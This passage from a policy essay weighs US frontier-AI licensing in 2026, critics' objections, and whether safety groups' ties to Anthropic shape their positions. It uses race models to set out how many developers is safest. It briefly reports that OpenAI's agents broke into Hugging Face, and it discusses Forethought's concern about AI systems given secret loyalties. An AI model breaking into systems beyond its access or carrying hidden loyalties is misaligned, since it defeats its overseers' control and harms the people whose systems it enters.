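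GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable was unavailable, so OpenAI may have won customers from Anthropic before it faced restrictions too. Kahn reports that many businesses concluded they needed a fallback in case Washington switched off another American model. This view was especially common in Europe, but American companies also talked more about open models, the most capable of which were Chinese. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. It is unclear how many customers switched. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which shook investors' confidence in America's lead, but the company would presumably have released it without the restrictions too.

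As far as the public record shows, officials did not restrict any small developer's model. Small companies were affected mainly as customers, since those outside the approved groups could not use the newest models.

The two restricted developers may do better in the long run because they have been through the process and have commented on the framework. Similar experience helped drug companies. Anthropic also began working with the government, Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Kahn noted that the group did not initially include OpenAI, though Anthropic said others could join. If officials adopt the scale, they will judge a newcomer's model by criteria that its competitors helped write.

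### The critics' case

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI and that the White House's version may be worse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he agrees with Ball that a licensing law would at least give companies reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them, and he objects that officials acted against Fable on verbal evidence. He expects such informal control to reward companies on good terms with the president.

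He also says the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, so by his own account a statute does not prevent favouritism. A statute does leave a record that a court or newspaper can examine. Small companies need that protection more than large ones, because they are less likely to get a meeting at the White House when something goes wrong.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, made a broader case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, before Trump signed the June order. He warned of delays and compliance costs, and pointed out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He predicted that developers would compete less on technical merit and more on "regulatory positioning", while foreign companies and publishers of open models would avoid the burden.

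The aircraft comparison has held up poorly, since the restrictions in June and July each lasted less than three weeks. His prediction about positioning has held up better, given the competition for trusted-partner status. The exemption for Chinese open models also left American closed developers with a burden that some foreign rivals did not share, which puts the largest American companies at a disadvantage instead of protecting them.

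Castro would give CAISI more money and have it partner with leading developers. This avoids delay, but it could give those developers the same advantage that Carpenter and colleagues found in drug approval, because CAISI would get to know their models and staff much better than those of other developers. Voluntary testing, like government approval, therefore needs some provision for newcomers.

Andrew Ferguson, the Trump administration's chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He prefers to enforce existing laws strictly and has opened an investigation into several leading developers.

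### Design features that limit entrenchment

Defenders of approval reply that a well-written law could avoid most of these problems. Exempting small developers is the simplest remedy, and most proposals include it. *Certified Safe* recommends letting the regulator raise or lower its compute threshold, with light duties for less risky models and full certification for the largest projects. Phasing in duties this way would also reduce the sudden jump in costs for a growing company. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using compute only as a first screen, as the 2023 white paper did, because developers can design a training run to stay just under the threshold.

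*Certified Safe* also suggests subsidies for small and new companies, paid for with fees from the companies under review. Such fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion the FDA spent on the safety of medical products in 2024. *Certified Safe* describes the burden on newcomers as fairly easy to solve with subsidies and extra help from the regulator. That is too optimistic, because a subsidy pays for the review but does not give a newcomer a history with the agency. An agency that depends on fees from large developers may also hesitate to upset them.

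A deadline for the regulator would limit delay. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If developers could release a model unless an AI regulator objected within 30 days, both leading developers and newcomers could plan for the wait. But a short-staffed agency might run out of time and let a harmful model through.

Publishing the standards would do the most to reduce uncertainty and unequal access, and it takes little effort. Officials could publish who has to submit a model, how long the government has to decide and how a developer can appeal. These rules don't become outdated when a new model appears. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials had finished it, which is a fair concern about technical tests but not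 about these rules. Officials could also keep the test questions secret, as examiners do, and still tell every developer what the tests cover.

Independent evaluators could help newcomers if any developer could hire one at a reasonable price and officials had to accept its findings. But they could also preserve large developers' advantage. An evaluator that has worked inside Google for years will understand Google's next model faster than a start-up's first, and may charge the start-up more per dollar of sales. The six companies that signed the September accord will gain experience with outside auditors before anyone else.

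Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The new agency would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. That might produce better technical rules than those the White House wrote in June, but small developers would need guaranteed seats, or their largest competitors could decide what they must prove.

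Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading AI developers publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule in exchange for protection from antitrust law. The developers want that protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Independent evaluators would check the risks of the open-weight models before release, and start-ups could then build on American models without training their own. The evaluators would have to be cautious, since nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and the developers would probably publish only models that no longer earned them much. The plan would help companies that build products on AI more than those trying to overtake the leading developers.

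## What safety groups stand to gain from licensing

Critics who suspect safety groups of wanting licensing to protect the leading AI developers can point to four possible reasons. A group's donors or staff may have a stake in one of those developers. The group may expect work testing models, or its members may hope for jobs at a new regulator. They may also believe that a few cautious developers are safer than many, and so welcome that protection even if they gain nothing from it.

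### Money

The closest financial ties are with Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes several. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its main funder. This matters because Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, is one of the most prominent defenders of safety advocates.

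Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weak source for a sum this large, the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. They can no longer profit from those shares personally, but a higher share price would still give them more to donate.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. The round valued the company at $623 million, as the Estonian newspaper Äripäev reported in *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Anthropic went public in November 2026 at about 2,400 times that value. Later rounds diluted early investors' stakes, and the size of Tallinn's is not public.

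Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. Safety groups have received little of this wealth so far, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Coefficient expects to give away only about $2 billion this year across all its causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), so even a small part of the Anthropic money could transform the funding of AI safety. The technology site TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the valuations of frontier AI companies.

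The groups handle this conflict of interest differently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the groups that might review the company's safety claims.

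These ties would give donors a reason to want licensing only if it made Anthropic more valuable. Anthropic lost sales because of the June 2026 restrictions, but an investor might still expect a more orderly system to keep out competitors in the long run. Nobody publishes a list of safety researchers who own shares in frontier developers, and individual donations often leave no public record.

Donors could also influence the movement without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which groups grow. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". If she is right, groups that want to halt AI development stay small, while groups whose proposals Anthropic finds acceptable hire more staff and meet more officials. But Coefficient may instead have judged PauseAI US ineffective, and Coefficient's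 chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient's records of rejected applications would help to settle the question, but outsiders cannot see them.

### Work for evaluators

Regulation that requires testing creates demand for testers. Some non-profits already do this kind of work for developers. Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, was one of two organisations OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face.

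In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators, "such as METR", much the same access to AI companies as employees have. The lawyer Preston Byrne, who represents clients against foreign internet regulators, objected in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026). He compared the evaluators to the organisations that advised social media companies on online safety, which he regards as censors, and predicted that a new set of non-profits would behave no better. He also argued that writing software is generally protected speech in America, so overseeing software development threatens a constitutional right in a way that supervising banks does not.

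Compulsory audits would bring evaluators work, so evaluators have a reason to support them, but they can do so without supporting licences for models. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of large developers without making them wait for approval. An evaluator looking for business should also want many developers, since each would need an audit. If the industry shrank to one or two companies, they could dictate terms to the evaluator.

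A self-interested evaluator would have more reason to want licences for evaluators, because these could keep out its competitors. That is a real risk in the FRONTIER Act. METR refuses company money, which is evidence against a simple profit motive, though it could still gain prestige and inside knowledge. There is no public record of how much revenue other evaluators expect from regulation.

### Posts and access

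Berger told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators might later hire the people it has paid to train. Fellowships and former colleagues had already brought people from the safety movement into government. A licensing agency would offer them more jobs, with far more power, than a testing institute does.

That does not mean they would get those posts, as the swift dismissal of CAISI's new head showed. Advocates who mainly wanted influence would have good reason to prefer an agency with a large technical staff and some protection from the White House. Most proposals from safety groups involve expert staff or outside evaluators, but so would a proposal from anyone who simply wanted competent decisions. The proposals are therefore weak evidence of whether the groups hoped for jobs.

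### The belief that fewer developers are safer

Some people in the safety movement say openly that competition between AI developers is dangerous. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, from the research group AI Impacts, argues that it would be better for AI companies to merge or cooperate with their competitors. A single company with a clear lead would have room to move cautiously, if it wanted to. AI Impacts notes that competition law usually treats such mergers as a problem, because competition speeds up progress and lowers prices. Faster progress is a drawback, though, if the progress itself might be catastrophic.

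The same article opposes letting one company control the whole supply chain, but its argument supports monopolies at each stage as long as different companies hold them. It describes a hypothetical industry with one chip maker, one data supplier and one company at each later stage. Any of these companies could slow development if AI became frightening, because the others could not turn to a competitor.

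Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, connects licensing with consolidation more directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). He suggests that training and releasing frontier models might eventually require regulators' approval, and he would make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance. Separately, he proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies, and that this project eventually absorb the remaining ones. He expects these companies to profit from it, so his plan could entrench some of them. But he ranks private projects below national and allied ones for safety, security and legitimacy.

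Two proposals went further. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would allow only a single international institution to develop advanced AI, and would outlaw training above a set amount of computation anywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same institution and says it would give the world democratic oversight of the technology. Both proposals would concentrate power, but by taking frontier research away from Anthropic, OpenAI and every other company, so wanting fewer developers is different from wanting to protect the existing ones.

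### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave this belief a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can speed up by neglecting safety. It has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
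- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

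In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

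*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

The other cases have longer formulas. Applying them with the same enmity of 0.5 gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (*µ* = 1), 2 teams | *µ* = 1, 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (*µ* = 5), 2 teams | *µ* = 5, 5 teams |
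|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, but they can also lower it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When skill matters a lot, five teams are safer than two because the best of five is less likely to be weak. In this example, the effect reverses at a *µ* of about 3.8. If everyone's capability is public, extra teams raise the risk because the leader tends to have a closer rival. AI companies publish test results for their released models but keep results for later models secret, so their situation lies somewhere between the last two rows.

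In the model, risk can also fall without reducing the number of developers. In the simplest case, risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so halving enmity reduces risk as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging teams. A licensing law could also set a minimum safety level (*s*). If every team had to choose an *s* of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, however many teams took part. An advocate can therefore use the model to defend licensing while hoping that it drives no developers out.

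### Fewer racers or common rules

More recent work supports the view that common rules can reduce risk more than having fewer competitors can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning the market, but it also risks a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. Gan, an economist, assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe when three companies race, a figure from a published scenario, so only the comparisons are informative.

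| Arrangement in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 53% |
| Three companies under a common speed limit, with at most a year's delay | 47% |
| Three companies under a common speed limit, with no cap on delay | 6% |

Having two companies instead of three reduces the risk, but even a rule that delays all three by no more than a year reduces it slightly more. Gan also finds that if companies published every discovery immediately, they would slow down as much as under the full common rule, because none could get ahead. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that safety requires closed development, though Gan warns that real companies publish late and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

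The rule in Gan's model limits the speed of research, whereas most licensing proposals concern release. *Certified Safe* comes closer to Gan's rule because it would require permission before training.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and finds that racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Reducing the number of developers from ten to two would therefore not end the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Licensing could therefore lead weaker companies to take more risks if it left them in the race but far from the lead. However, players in an experiment do not face regulators or lose companies, so they may be more reckless than real executives.

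### Safety arguments against concentrated power

In the race model, a working AI is a success for the team that built it, and no variable represents how that team then treats everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers that question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that if progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the world, including whether to share power.

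Another paper from the research group, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively concludes that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good. It agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies. But the merger might also prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the models, so it is unclear whether racing would fall overall. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's systems or publish research to look responsible.

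Forethought mainly fears a coup. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. People inside it could also more easily give AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group, because fewer independent experts could discover them. The project would probably also work closely with the government, which would remove another check. Forethought considers safeguards such as letting many companies sell access to the project's models, but asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

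This is a strong objection to *MAGIC* and to the promise of democratic oversight in *Taking control*. It applies less directly to licensing three or four competing developers, who could still expose one another. But requiring approval also gives officials a say over who gets the best models, and they could use that power to favour political allies.

Other writers who take AI risk seriously reject concentration more firmly. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons but objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He proposes a public research commons with enough computing power for academics to do frontier work. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licensing could make the risks worse, because computer security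 has generally benefited from dealing with flaws openly. This resembles Howard's argument and has the same weakness, since openness may help attackers more than defenders.

### Whether safety groups want to choose who controls AI

The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, accepts that most people who warn of catastrophe are sincere. It argues that they still want control, because they think only they and people like them can be trusted with such a powerful technology. In its view, some want to stop development but would settle for a few approved developers, while companies such as Anthropic present themselves as the careful ones. It says both groups want permanent gatekeepers who can exclude start-ups, open-source developers and auditors who disagree with them.

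This is a better argument than the accusation of greed. Many of the people who fund safety research, evaluate models, work at Anthropic or advise officials know one another and think alike. Transformer warns that donations from Anthropic staff could make their worldview even more dominant among the groups that monitor the company. If those people also wrote the standards for licences, a developer with different ideas about risk might never get a fair hearing, even if nobody involved was corrupt.

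The history of Anthropic gives the argument some support. In the race model, founding another frontier developer increases *n*, so an investor who simply wanted fewer competitors should have hesitated. Tallinn instead led a large investment in Anthropic. He may have thought that the race would continue anyway and that a careful company should be in it. That is reasonable, but it is also a judgement about who ought to build AI, which is what the critics complain about.

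The Dossier wrongly treats the two groups as allies with the same goal. Many campaigners who want development halted do not want Anthropic in charge, and they objected loudly to its October draft bill. Any licensing law determines who may build something, so this is not peculiar to AI advocates. It matters more whether elected officials can change the rules, courts can review decisions and newcomers can qualify. The FRONTIER Act at least provides for hearings. The critics' charge fits *MAGIC* much better, because it would forbid anyone else to compete.

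### Conduct that costs the companies

Some advocates have acted against the interests of the companies they supposedly serve. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business ahead of safety in the October draft, and other advocates also attacked the draft. If they had been protecting Anthropic's share price just before its public offering, they would have had good reason to welcome the bill or keep quiet. Their objections are evidence against a financial motive, but not against the suspicion that they want control, because they were asking for stronger powers.

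The pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023 would have weakened OpenAI's lead rather than entrenched it, by stopping the company from training a successor to GPT-4 while competitors caught up. A cynic could reply that Anthropic was one of those competitors and that Tallinn had invested in it. PauseAI US's position is harder to explain by commercial interest, since a general halt to frontier development would hurt every leading company.

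Some calls for licensing are also hostile to the companies. Before Anthropic's listing, an essay in Common Dreams proposed that Congress bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public until they had a federal licence. Under its proposal, regulators could pause training whatever a company had promised its suppliers. The essay also suggested criminal liability for directors after a catastrophe, and warned that once pension funds owned the shares, millions of investors would have a reason to resist any slowdown. Such a law would have delayed the fortune that many safety groups now hope to share.

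Several people have given up their own money. Alexander cites Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", probably giving up millions of dollars in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo had taken a similar risk when he left OpenAI. It is hard to believe that either was trying to make his former employer more valuable. But leaving can increase a person's public influence, and a few resignations are little evidence of the motives of advocates who never owned shares.

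### Why an incentive does not prove a motive

People who fear AI helped found Anthropic, and others with the same fear fund safety groups and support regulation. Financial ties among these people and organizations would therefore exist even if nobody's opinions depended on money. The ties justify checking the groups' arguments and asking for disclosure, but they are weak evidence of why anyone supports licensing. Treating them as proof would also mean dismissing investors who oppose regulation and stand to profit from its absence.

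To identify a motive, one has to look for cases in which different motives would lead people to do different things.

| Possible reason | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A group softens its demands after its donors acquire a stake, while similar groups do not | The group backs measures that would lower the value of that stake |
| Work | An evaluator opposes effective safety measures because they need no audits | It refuses fees, or makes it easier for other evaluators to compete |
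| Influence | Advocates support broad powers only when their allies would exercise them | They support strict limits on an agency their allies would run |
| Belief that fewer developers are safer | Advocates oppose help for newcomers that meet the same safety standards | They design licences that make entry easier |

*Certified Safe* does well on the last test because it recommends subsidies for small and new companies. AI Impacts does not need testing because it openly says it prefers fewer competitors. Dated records of donations, shareholdings and changes in policy would make the first test possible. Emails or drafts might show whether an advocate privately gave a different reason.

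The reaction to the events of June is poor evidence of whether safety advocates want influence. Many condemned the White House for deciding case by case, but they had little influence there and might have objected for that reason alone. A better test would be a future administration that was friendlier to safety groups and used the same informal powers. Advocates who objected to the method in 2026 should object again, even if their former colleagues were making the decisions.
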